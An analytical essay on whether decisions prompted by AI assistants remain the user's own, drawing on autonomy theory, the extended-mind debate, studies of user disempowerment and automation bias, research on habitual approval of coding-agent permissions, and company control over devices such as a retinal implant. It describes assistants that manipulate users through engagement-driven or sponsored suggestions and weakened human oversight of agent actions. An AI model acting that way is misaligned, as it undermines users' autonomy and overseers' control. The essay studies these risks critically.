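If Nadia's sister had suggested resigning, or Nadia had got the idea from a novel, few people would doubt that the idea was her own. Autonomy does not require her to be the ultimate source of her desires. *AI as IA* (2025), which is about using AI to enhance human thinking, concludes that the same considerations of autonomy apply to human and AI advisers.

That seems right in principle, because neither Dworkin's nor Christman's conditions depend on whether the adviser is human. It should therefore not matter that the assistant is a machine, that it raised the idea unasked or that it wrote the letter. In the later version of his notes, Christman (2025) even cites work that counts technology among the scaffolding people need to live autonomously. Accurate prediction should not matter by itself either. If the sister had known for months that Nadia would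 resign, the resignation would still be Nadia's.

Schiller and colleagues are less comfortable. They apply Frankfurt's idea to assistants that draw up plans from data about the user's behaviour, and ask whether a user who follows such a plan can fully own her actions. They leave the question open, but suggest several ways an AI adviser could differ from a human one.

Hidden aims are probably the most important. Schiller and colleagues worry that systems optimised for engagement may learn to elicit desires that keep people using them. Suppose people who are changing jobs talk to their assistants twice as much, and training has rewarded the model for longer conversations. Nadia would probably have objected if she had known, so her approval would fail Christman's test. A recruiter who earns a commission has a hidden aim too, but Nadia can ask him about it, whereas possibly no one at the assistant's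 company decided that it should encourage resignations. She also can't count on noticing the influence herself. When a slanted assistant shifted writers' opinions, most of those writers denied that it had affected them.

Personalisation can help or harm. A good friend also chooses her words to suit Nadia, and advice is better when it takes account of Nadia's savings. Personalisation becomes dangerous when a system selects arguments because she will accept them, whether or not they are sound. Advertisers have tried to create desires for decades, but as Schiller and colleagues note, they needed people to analyse the audience and write the material. An AI system can do both for each user and keep refining its approach.

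The number of other people who received the same suggestion has little direct effect on whether Nadia's decision is her own. But wide use of the same model can make it harder for her to check the decision. If she asks three friends and each consults that model before replying, she may mistake one opinion for three independent ones.

An AI assistant also has no stakes of its own. Schiller and colleagues say that, unlike a human assistant, it doesn't advise from a position in life. The sister might have to lend Nadia money if the plan fails, which gives her a reason to be careful, but she might also want Nadia to keep a steady job for selfish reasons. Having no stakes therefore makes the assistant neither more nor less trustworthy overall, but it means Nadia can't judge its advice by what it stands to gain or lose.

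### When approval is enough

A person who approves of an AI's idea makes it her own if she would still stand by it when calm, had a real chance to examine and reject it, and did not judge it by standards that someone had given her in a way she would have resisted. A new idea can meet these conditions after two weeks of thought, or perhaps in a minute if it fits values she settled long ago. Someone who approves a proposal without meeting these conditions has not yet made it her own, though she may be responsible for acting on it. She can still do so later. For example, Nadia might examine her reasons after resigning and find that she would do it again.

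Philosophers disagree about whether all these conditions are necessary. Those who follow Frankfurt require only that Nadia's motives agree with her own point of view, wherever that came from. Others require her to be able to recognise good reasons for staying, or to revise her motives through her own reasoning. Incompatibilists hold that nobody governs herself if earlier events beyond her control determine her motives, so they think manipulation only makes visible a problem shared by all choices determined in this way.

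The dispute is hardest to settle when the person is content. Suppose Nadia, happy in a new career ten years later, learns that the assistant taught her to value growth to keep her talking to it. She thinks it over and does not want her old values back. Frankfurt's followers would say the choice was hers all along. On Christman's account, the choice was not hers when she made it if she would have resisted the assistant's influence at the time. Her contentment doesn't show which view is right, because Beth is just as content.

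## Could the AI be part of the person's mind?

Philosophers who disagree about whether Nadia's wish to resign was her own usually assume that her assistant is outside her. The extended-mind thesis, that tools outside the body can be literal parts of a person's mind, challenges that assumption. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) proposed it in *The extended mind*.

### From Tetris to a notebook

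Clark and Chalmers begin their argument with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in her imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button that turns it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds including the time to select the button. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, not only to put it in place. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue that if the implant's work is part of her thinking, so is the button's, because it does the same job and differs only in being outside her head.

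They generalise this into what philosophers now call the parity principle. Under this principle, a process in the outside world is part of a person's thinking if we would readily call the same process thinking when it happened inside the head.

Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, hears about it too, recalls the address and walks there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she thought about it, because the information was in her memory, ready to guide her. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the information was in his notebook, ready to guide him.

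One could object that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believed the address was in her memory. Otto uses his notebook just as automatically, so the extra belief is "one step too many" for him as well. Their claim is about stored beliefs, and they accept that conscious experience may depend only on what happens inside the head.

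### An assistant instead of a notebook

Four features make Otto's notebook a clear case, according to Clark and Chalmers. Suppose he replaces it with an AI assistant, tells it what he learns and asks it whatever he needs to know:

| Condition | Notebook | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes | Yes, if he uses it all day |
| He can get the information easily | Yes | Usually, though the answer may vary with how he asks |
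| He trusts the information automatically | Yes | Depends on him |
| He consciously accepted the information in the past | Yes | Yes for what he told it, no for anything new |

An occasional lost connection would not disqualify the assistant from being part of the person's mind. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark either, and Inga keeps her beliefs while she sleeps.

The trust condition is harder to judge. In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would probably fail several conditions, except perhaps for an unusually reliant and trusting user. In *Memento's Revenge*, a later defence of the thesis, Clark wrote that Google on a phone would fail because people do not automatically believe what it finds. A single fluent answer from an assistant that knows Otto's habits may be easier to accept than a page of links, so some users will probably meet the trust condition.

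The condition of past acceptance excludes most of what makes an AI assistant useful. The museum's address qualifies if Otto told it to the assistant last month, but a new answer about which exhibition he would enjoy does not, because he has not accepted it before. Clark and Chalmers were unsure about this condition because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. Clark's later list leaves it out.

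But without the condition, the thesis implies that Otto already believes everything the assistant could tell him about the kings of Denmark, even though he has never asked. He would trust the answers and could get them in seconds. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat. The strongest case for counting the assistant as part of Otto's mind therefore covers only the notes he gave it.

### Trust without checking

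Clark says Otto must not feel compelled to keep double-checking his notebook. If someone tampered with it and Otto became cautious, the notebook would stop being part of his mind. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic endorsement as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong. It concludes that someone who uses a language model well has "consulted, not extended". It prefers the term "AI extenders", from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold, for tools that add to a person's abilities without requiring automatic trust.

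Accepting the assistant's answers without checking them would make it part of Otto's mind, but this habit also removes his protection against its mistakes. If he compares every answer with his old notes, he will catch a wrong address, but the assistant is then only a source he consults. Without that check, it works more like a memory, and he will go to the wrong street when it gives him a wrong address.

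The conflict is only partial, because Clark says that information should not *usually* be subject to critical scrutiny, and people do occasionally check their memories. Otto's daughter could compare ten of the assistant's answers with his notes each month while he kept trusting it day to day. This would catch frequent errors, though it could easily miss a rare one.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised a related worry that other people can tamper with information stored outside the body. Clark replied that what matters is how much people guard against this. If Otto doesn't worry about forged entries, perhaps his notebook is as secure as it needs to be.

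That inference is reasonable for a notebook in a coat pocket, because a forger would have to get hold of it and imitate Otto's handwriting. It is much weaker for an AI assistant. Most people who wrote with a slanted assistant did not notice the slant, so a user's lack of suspicion is weak evidence that nobody is influencing the answers.

### When the tool has suggestions of its own

Unlike a notebook, a generative system produces sentences that nobody put into it. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to clay that begins to shape itself by anticipating the potter's hands. Earlier theories of extended thinking assumed that only the person generated anything, so a tool she barely noticed was just following her. A smart racket that corrects a tennis player's swing also feels like part of her arm, but it intervenes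 in the stroke at a scale she isn't fully aware of.

An assistant can also change without Otto doing anything. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto, identical to Otto in body and brain, who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. They say that Twin Otto believes the museum is on 51st Street, because that is where he will go. Suppose that while Otto is asleep, an update changes the address his assistant gives from 53rd to 51st Street. By the same reasoning, Otto would wake up with a different belief, although nothing in his head had changed. The condition of past acceptance would rule this out, since he never accepted the new address. Clark and Chalmers raise the question of a tampered notebook but do not answer it.

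An AI assistant can also serve people other than its user. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo imagine a diner who has ordered fish on a hot day and can't decide on a wine. Her smart glasses, which have data on her tastes and the menu, suggest a white wine whose maker has paid for the promotion. She might have chosen that wine herself, or either of two others on the list. If the maker of one of those had paid instead, she would probably have ordered that one. Her tastes narrowed the choice to three wines, and the payment determined which one she ordered.

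Clark applied the extended-mind thesis to generative AI in *Nature Communications* in 2025. *The Library Theorem* (2026) reports that he considers large language models candidates for this kind of coupling with a person's thinking. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, Clark, Smart and Clowes see the thesis and the technology converging in language models that retrieve stored documents before they answer. An assistant that retrieved Otto's own notes and repeated them faithfully would closely resemble his notebook. One that used the notes to recommend a new plan would differ from it in the ways just described.

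Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo think that generative AI needs its own concept, which they call midtention. It lies between an intention formed within a person and a process extended into her tools. Midtention happens when an AI's contributions become part of a person's intentional creation of something, while she keeps some sense of agency or authorship over the result. For example, a speaker who can't find the right word for a philosopher's difficult prose accepts "abstruse" from a colleague and makes it her own. Autocomplete can supply a word mid-sentence in the same way. They think most current chatbot use, in which a person sends a request and gets back a finished text, is closer to conversation.

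Midtention describes well how an intention can take shape between a person and a machine. But the definition requires only a *sense* of authorship, which may be mistaken, so it can apply even when the AI determined nearly everything that mattered. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo acknowledge that people may adopt a suggestion out of trust, laziness or fear that their own work would be worse, and that feeling like the author does not guarantee that the result is fully authentic. A system tuned to everything a person has written might seem more authentically hers, but the company that tuned it may also have made it serve the company's own goals.

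### Part of the mind, or only connected to it?

Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of concluding that a tool is part of a thinker because the two interact closely. Nerve cells are coupled to the muscles they control, but they are not part of those muscles.

In their own view, thinking must involve content that does not depend on convention. The words in Otto's notebook mean what they do because English speakers use them that way, whereas his brain states have meaning without that agreement. Clark replies that he never claimed a notebook could think by itself, and that a single neuron can't either. He imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their brains and read them later. He argues that we would count those pictures as part of the Martians'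 memory, even though printed words get their meaning from convention.

The exchange doesn't settle where the mind's boundary lies. Adams and Aizawa allow that some elements of a thought process may lack content of the required kind, as long as the process has some. Otto's brain supplies such content whenever he reads his notes, so this requirement alone doesn't show whether the notebook is part of the process or just provides information to it. Adams and Aizawa also concede that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive.

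AI has weakened another part of their case. They argued that brains process information differently from phones, computers and DVD players, and pointed out that only brains could handle language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars. AI systems now do all three, though perhaps very differently from brains. This helps Clark only to a limited extent, because the more an assistant can do by itself, the more it looks like a second thinker instead of a part of Otto.

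Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offers a more cautious alternative called the embedded view, which holds that thinking depends heavily on things outside the head but that those things remain outside the mind. He compares this to Germany's invasion of Poland, which nobody can fully understand without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, even though that economy was not part of the invasion. Rupert says we should prefer the embedded view if it explains human thinking as well as the extended view does, because it departs less from what we already accept.

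Clark and Chalmers would answer that it is simpler to treat Otto and his notebook as one system. This works because the notebook stays the same, so mentioning it in every explanation adds nothing. But an AI assistant may answer the same question differently tomorrow. If Otto relied on one, then to predict where he would go, we would need to know about the assistant's latest update and perhaps about who has paid its maker. Treating the assistant as separate would explain his actions better, so the embedded view seems the better starting point for generative systems.

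Some defenders of the extended mind now argue that a tool can be part of the mind by complementing the brain, even if it doesn't do what a brain does. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), which treats AI-related delusions as distributed between people and their tools, describes this "second wave". On this view, the brain and the tool together carry out a process that would not be the same without the tool. This removes the objection that AI works differently from a brain. But supporters of the embedded view also accept that tools change how people think, so that change does not show that the tool is part of the mind.

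The view that an active AI system is better seen as a partner has more in its favour. The colleague who supplied the word "abstruse" was a partner in the conversation, and an assistant can do much the same. However, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that AI systems are not autonomous agents, so people cannot negotiate with them as they would with another person. Even if the assistant were a partner, it might still be part of Otto's mind. Clark and Chalmers allow that one member of a very interdependent couple could hold some of the other's beliefs, and that a waiter could store a regular customer's beliefs about which meals he likes.

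### If the AI is part of the mind, who decides?

Suppose Clark is right and Otto's assistant is part of his mind. Otto asks it for directions to the Museum of Modern Art. Its maker has a deal with another museum, so the assistant sends him there instead. It would be odd to conclude that Otto chose the other museum just because part of his mind did.

Parts of a brain can also act against a person's considered aims. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to abstain, but a craving in his own head moves his hand. Many of the Amsterdam patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder fought compulsions that their own brains produced. An impulse can therefore come from a person's own brain without expressing what the person wants, so being part of an extended mind can't guarantee that it does. Whether Otto could make the choice his own by approving it afterwards is a separate question.

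Clark's reply to another critic, Keith Butler, supports this separation. Butler argued that the notebook cannot be part of Otto's mind because his brain always makes the final choice. Clark applied the same standard within the brain. If only the frontal lobes made the final choice, Butler's standard would exclude the rest of the brain, including a person's long-term memories. But those memories are surely part of her mind, although they decide nothing. Clark concludes that something can be part of a mind without having ultimate control. He can't then use the fact that an assistant is part of Otto's mind as evidence that Otto controls it.

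The thesis complicates the test of dependence. If the assistant is part of Otto, replacing its model changes Otto, and he trivially determines whatever the model determines. The test therefore has to compare two parts of the extended Otto, the assistant and what he wants on reflection. If he would have ended up at the other museum whatever he wanted, and only a different model would have sent him elsewhere, the assistant determined where he went.

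A person can also control something that isn't part of their mind. When a taxi takes Otto wherever he asks, he controls where it goes, though hardly anyone would call it part of his mind.

The assistant's output might be his in a weaker sense. If Inga misremembers the address and walks to 51st Street, the mistake is hers. On the extended view, Twin Otto's wrong entry is his own mistake in the same way. But if a company's update had inserted the wrong address, the error would be more like one caused by a surgeon tampering with Inga's memory. It would affect what Otto believed without being his doing.

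### Can altering a tool harm a person?

Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be morally equivalent to interfering with the person. If Otto's notebook is part of his memory, burning it is more like injuring his brain than destroying his property. The same could apply when a company alters or withdraws an AI assistant.

The harm can be serious on the embedded view too. Rupert discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of elderly people who can look after themselves at home, where familiar objects remind them to, but not in an institution. Dennett described moving them as "literally separating them from large parts of their minds". A supporter of the embedded view would say they had lost supports their minds depended on. On either view, they can no longer look after themselves. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) similarly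 argues that even if an AI system is only scaffolding for someone's thinking, anyone who systematically disrupts it needs a justification in proportion to what they cut off.

Much of the moral weight therefore comes from how much someone depends on a tool and how easily she can replace it. The extended-mind thesis matters more when a change is an improvement. Suppose Otto's assistant has stored an old address for his doctor, and its maker corrects the entry without his consent. If the assistant is an outside aid, the maker has repaired a product, but if it is part of Otto's memory, the maker has changed one of his beliefs.

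## When people rely on an assistant all day, do they still decide?

Someone who uses an assistant all day gives it many chances to decide things for her, whether or not it is part of her mind. Some people already come close to all-day use. Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, reports that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, average 20 hours a week with it.

A user can slip from directing an assistant to accepting its proposals in three ways. She may ask it what to say or do and follow the script. She may ask it a question and adopt the answer without checking. Or she may let it act for her and approve its requests out of habit. She usually starts the exchange in all three cases, so knowing who started it doesn't show whether she is still directing the assistant.

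### Asking for a script

The best evidence on scripts comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which examined about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and colleagues looked for what they call situational disempowerment. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values, meaning her lasting principles rather than passing preferences. In one example, someone who cares about a forest has no time to write a public comment on a plan to clear it, so she asks an AI to draft one, and the draft misstates her position. Her beliefs and values are intact, but the action doesn't fit them.

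A transcript rarely shows a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, meaning features of a conversation that make disempowerment more likely. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls both the treatment and what the patient understands about it, but she may still do exactly what the patient wants.

One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a scale from none to severe. Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study:

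| Potential for | What happens in the conversation | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms or supplies doubtful beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user asks it to judge what is right or wrong | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions that involve her values | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

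Action distortion is the most common type at the two lower levels and the rarest at the severe level. This may be partly because a severe rating required the user to hand over many decisions in different parts of life, but the researchers looked at each conversation separately. Someone who asked about her job on Monday and her marriage on Tuesday could therefore appear as two moderate cases.

The rates also depended heavily on the topic. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with about 5 percent for healthcare and for society and culture, and less than 1 percent for software development. (The chart in Anthropic's summary puts the figure for relationships nearer 9.5 percent.)

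In one group of conversations, Claude wrote ready-to-send romantic messages, complete with emojis, and told users how many hours to wait before replying. These conversations ran for 50 to 100 or more exchanges. Users apparently sent the text with little or no change, then came back for the next line. Others asked for scripts for break-ups, job interviews and legal documents. In extreme cases, people consulted Claude before almost everything they did, including whether to shower or eat first. Anthropic found severe dependence of this kind in about 1 in 2,500 conversations.

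The study also found signs in 0.018 percent of conversations, or about 270 of the 1.5 million, that people had acted on what Claude wrote and regretted it. Users had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached to partners, former partners and relatives, then returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me". That may not be any user's exact wording, because a language model summarised the conversations and gave illustrative quotations to protect privacy. The true number of such cases is probably higher, because someone who regrets a message has little reason to tell the assistant. But people also regret messages they wrote themselves, so regret doesn't prove that a user approved Claude's script without thinking about it. Users who did may also have no regrets if the message turned out well.

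Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Ratings fell below average when users had apparently acted on a script or a moral verdict and regretted it, but users who had apparently acted on a false belief still rated the conversation favourably. AI companies use human ratings in training, so they could end up rewarding disempowering answers. Sharma and colleagues tested one model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer. Using it to select Claude's answers did not make disempowering answers much more or less common.

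In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a shift in what people talk about can't fully explain the increase. But the people who leave ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and personal conversations make up a larger share of the rated conversations. The researchers could not tell whether people were handing over more decisions.

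Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, so the company was studying its own product, and its own model did the rating. More than 95 percent of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient standard on a scale with only four levels. The study also doesn't compare these users with people who ask a friend what to text. It shows that some users hand over very personal decisions, but not how often this leaves them worse off.

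### Accepting an answer without checking it

Long before chatbots, psychologists studied how people, often pilots, accept a machine's output without checking it. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka called this automation bias and distinguished two kinds of error. An operator makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and an error of commission when she follows the machine's wrong advice. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick reported a simulated flight task in which some people had an automated aid and others had only the instruments. Both groups could see the instruments, which were accurate, but the people with the aid missed more of the events it failed to flag.

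In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) argue that chatbots produce "cognitive surrender", in which a person stops reasoning and adopts the AI's answer as her own judgement. This is broader than relying on a calculator, where she hands over one task and goes on reasoning with the result.

In the first of three experiments, 359 people each tried to solve seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. About a third of the participants worked alone. The others could consult a chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation.

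People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0 percent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 percent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 percent of the time.

The 79.8 percent overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. The drop in accuracy gives a better estimate. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 points across all the puzzles, but people saw it on only 52.8 percent of them. If the chatbot affected only the puzzles on which people consulted it, wrong advice led to about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 puzzles on which people saw it (14.3 / 0.528). The same calculation for correct advice gives a gain of about 46 right answers per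 100.

People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77 percent on average, compared with 65 percent for those who worked alone. Their confidence did not fall significantly when more of the chatbot's answers had been wrong. Someone who has adopted a wrong answer may therefore not feel the doubt that would prompt her to check it.

People were more likely to follow wrong advice if they trusted AI more, and less likely if they scored higher on a short intelligence test. Wrong advice still reduced accuracy in Shaw and Nave's other two experiments, one of which added time pressure and the other payment for correct answers with immediate feedback. However, these puzzles are a hard test, because the chatbot was wrong about half the time and its wrong answers were the ones people already found tempting. An assistant that makes fewer or more obvious mistakes would mislead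 people less often.

### Approving an agent's actions by habit

An AI agent can take actions as well as answer questions. Claude Code, for example, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and in its manual mode it asks her permission first. She can approve or refuse each request, so if either answer were equally likely, each would supply 1 bit of information. If she approves a share p of the requests, the average is

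bits per request = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If a person approves 90 percent of requests, each decision carries an average of 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits of information. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude's permission requests but only 61 percent of the whole plans it proposes.

| Share approved | Bits per request |
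|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 61% (Claude Code plans) | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.47 |
| 97% (Claude Code permission requests) | 0.19 |
| 100% | 0 |

These figures are upper limits on what a user contributes by answering. If she refused one request in ten at random, she would score 0.47 bits, but her answers would be unrelated to what the agent was about to do. A user with a low figure can also have all the control she needs. If only 3 percent of the commands were harmful and she refused exactly those, she would supply 0.19 bits per request. Telling these users apart requires knowing whether they refuse the right commands.

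Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would refuse a dangerous command during a programming session. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Partway through the session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, a swap similar to the card trick in the choice-blindness experiments. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. They caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. Norman Mackworth found a similar decline in the 1940s. People watching a clock hand for rare double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour.

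The testers' 13.6 percent and the ordinary refusal rate of 3 percent together suggest that a user's approval is only weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose one command in 100 is dangerous. If users approve 86.4 percent of the dangerous commands and about 97 percent of the others, the dangerous share falls only from 1 percent of all commands to about 0.9 percent of approved ones. This estimate is rough because the two rates come from different groups, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose. But even if real users refused dangerous commands three times as often as the testers did, they would still approve most of them.

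An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six that it had missed, so using both would have raised the rate to 89.6 percent. Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026. The company therefore had an interest in the outcome, but that alone probably doesn't explain so large a gap. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

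### Why experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the period before this change, reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions. For people with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for people who had used it about ten times. (A turn is one stretch of work between the user's instruction and the moment Claude stops.)

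The rates of automatic approval and interruption can both rise because one form of supervision replaces the other. Someone who approves each command can object before it runs, so she rarely needs to interrupt. Once she lets the agent run without approval, interrupting becomes the main way to correct it. She may also have learned which mistakes to expect. Anthropic concludes that people can oversee an agent effectively without approving every action, as long as they can step in when it matters.

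That is a reasonable standard, but a higher interruption rate doesn't show that people meet it. Only 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also interrupt more on complex tasks, which experienced users may take on more often. Interrupting works only if the user notices the problem in time. Half of turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 the longest 0.1 percent ran for over 45 minutes, and few people watch a screen for that long.

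Claude also stopped to ask for clarification, and on complex tasks it did so more often than users interrupted it. These questions bring the user back into the decision without requiring her to watch. But the most common reason for stopping, in 35 percent of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. The user then chooses among options the machine has written, as Anna did with her four replies.

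People who approve commands with little thought do push back on questions about what they are trying to achieve, so the plan may be a better place to ask for approval. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, regardless of what it is capable of. They could ask the user for one careful decision about the plan, leave routine steps to an automated check, and interrupt her only for the few actions she couldn't undo.

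### Speaking a program's words

A person who approved everything would supply no information. In 2015, Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie created a spoken version of this case, which they called an echoborg. A chatbot composed replies, and a person heard them through an earpiece and repeated them aloud to someone sitting opposite. The vast majority of participants who did not know about the arrangement did not sense that they were talking to a machine, unlike people who read the same kind of replies on a screen.

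The echoborg repeated whatever words the chatbot gave her, so her own opinions about the topic made no difference to the conversation. She still held a veto, because she could have stopped speaking at any moment. She had agreed to lend her voice and knew that the words were not hers, so only the person she was talking to had a false impression.

Wearable assistants can advise people during ordinary conversations. In 2025, Tuochao Chen and colleagues described LlamaPIE, which listens to a conversation and gives its wearer short hints through an earphone without being asked. One model determines when to give a hint, and a larger one generates it. People who tried it strongly preferred it to no help and to an assistant that answered only on request. SocialMind, which Bufang Yang and colleagues also published in 2025, displays suggestions on smart glasses during a live conversation. Of its 20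 test users, 95 percent said they were willing to use it.

These users were not echoborgs, because they could ignore a hint or put it in their own words. But preference ratings don't show how much of the conversation the hints determined. Time pressure may matter more in conversation than in writing. A person can leave a drafted email until the next morning, but when speaking she has a second or two to decide whether a suggestion is what she means.

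### When deferring is the user's own decision

Handing over decisions often serves a person's aims. Most patients let a doctor choose the antibiotic, and they would be worse off choosing it themselves. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring is not in itself disempowering. Shaw and Nave accept that surrendering to a system with better judgement can be the best choice, and their results support this. If the chatbot were right half the time, people using it would average about 51 percent correct, compared with 46 percent alone. At the rates in their study, using it would raise the average score as long as it was right more than 36 percent of the time.

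Delegating differs from ratifying in that the person has examined the arrangement. Someone who delegates has decided what to hand over and why. She has some evidence that the adviser is good at the task and works for her, and she would take the task back if it went badly. She may never look at the individual proposals. Someone who ratifies approves a proposal without seriously examining either it or her reasons for trusting its source. In *Cognitive Surrender*, the software engineer Osmani (2026) similarly distinguishes delegating to an AI while still taking responsibility for the answer from feeling that there is nothing left to check.

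Suppose Maya tells her assistant to book the cheapest train that gets her to work before nine, and never reads the bookings. Tom asks his assistant every evening what to write to his girlfriend, and sends it. Both approve everything, so each approval supplies 0 bits. But Maya had already contributed through her instruction. If she started work at ten instead, she would change the instruction and get different trains. If Tom's feelings cooled and he went on asking the same question, his messages would stay as warm as before. The test of dependence therefore distinguishes Maya from Tom, even though their approval rates are the same.

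Tom could delegate too. If he found it hard to put feelings into words, he could tell the assistant what he feels and check that the message conveys it. The assistant would then be helping him say what he means, much as a speechwriter would. But he would find it harder than Maya to learn whether his assistant was reliable. Maya finds out every morning whether she has arrived on time, while Tom never sees how his girlfriend would have answered a different message, and what counts as a good message depends partly on what he wants from the relationship. Evidence of reliability is therefore weakest in personal matters, where Sharma and colleagues found the highest rates of disempowerment potential.

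Delegating can also turn into ratifying over time if a user stops checking whether her reasons for trusting the assistant still hold. She can prevent this without reviewing everything. Suppose an assistant makes 200 small decisions for her in a month, and ten of them go against her wishes. If she picks 20 at random and examines them properly, she has about a two in three chance of finding at least one of those ten. That would probably take less time than approving all 200, and she would be more likely to notice what was wrong.

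## Who can change or switch off the device, the user or its maker?

A user can check 20 of her assistant's decisions and find them all sensible, but its maker can update it the next day, and it may then behave differently. Most tightly coupled systems involve a third party like this, a company that writes the software, chooses the defaults, supplies the parts and often holds the data. The company sets most of the rules without taking part in individual actions, and it may one day close.

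### Five levers

A company can change or end someone's use of a device in five main ways:

1. Update: it installs new software, so the device responds differently to the same signal. It can also withhold an update that it promised.
2. Subscription: it makes a function depend on payment, so a user who stops paying may lose a feature or access to her own recordings.
3. Remote setting: it changes a limit or a permission, and the user cannot change it back without the company's software.
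4. Withdrawal of support: it stops providing parts, repairs and information. The device may work for years, until something breaks.
5. Removal: it asks for the implant back, or leaves the patient with so little support that doctors advise taking it out.

The user can usually switch the device off or stop wearing it, but to keep it running she needs whoever has the parts, software and expertise. The power to keep it running matters more to someone who relies on the device to control symptoms. Foulkes, Versalovic and colleagues (2026), in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Post-Trial Access to Maintenance*, point out that when deep brain stimulation stops, symptoms can return and sometimes become worse than before treatment.

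### An artificial eye without a manufacturer

The Argus II was a retinal implant from the Californian company Second Sight. It gave crude vision to people with retinitis pigmentosa, a genetic disease that destroys the eye's light-sensitive cells. In *How an investigation gave voice to people*, Strickland and Harris (2022) describe the year they spent tracing users, doctors and former employees after Second Sight ran out of money.

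A camera in the user's glasses sent video to a processing unit on the belt, which reduced each image to 60 black-and-white pixels. The glasses then transmitted the pattern to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw flashes and shades of grey. According to the *IEEE Spectrum* investigation, some could make out the stripes of a crosswalk, while others struggled with basic shapes.

More than 350 people received the implant. Renaissance Capital (2023) notes that US regulators approved it in 2013 under a humanitarian exemption, a route for rare conditions, so the market was small from the start. Second Sight charged about $150,000 per system in the United States and still lost money, according to its co-founder Robert Greenberg.

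In July 2019, Second Sight wrote to users that it was phasing out the Argus to focus on Orion, an implant that stimulates the brain directly. It promised to keep a full support team and said it had secured supplies. A former engineer told *IEEE Spectrum* that the company "didn't really support the basic Argus after that". Without telling its patients, the company laid off most of its remaining staff on 30 March 2020, and within weeks most of its equipment was up for auction.

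What this meant for users depended on what they needed:

- Jeroen Perk needed a part. His belt unit fell and shattered in November 2020, and he could no longer see anything. He asked other European users for help, and a former user and a doctor came forward with spare equipment. By February 2021 he had a working system.
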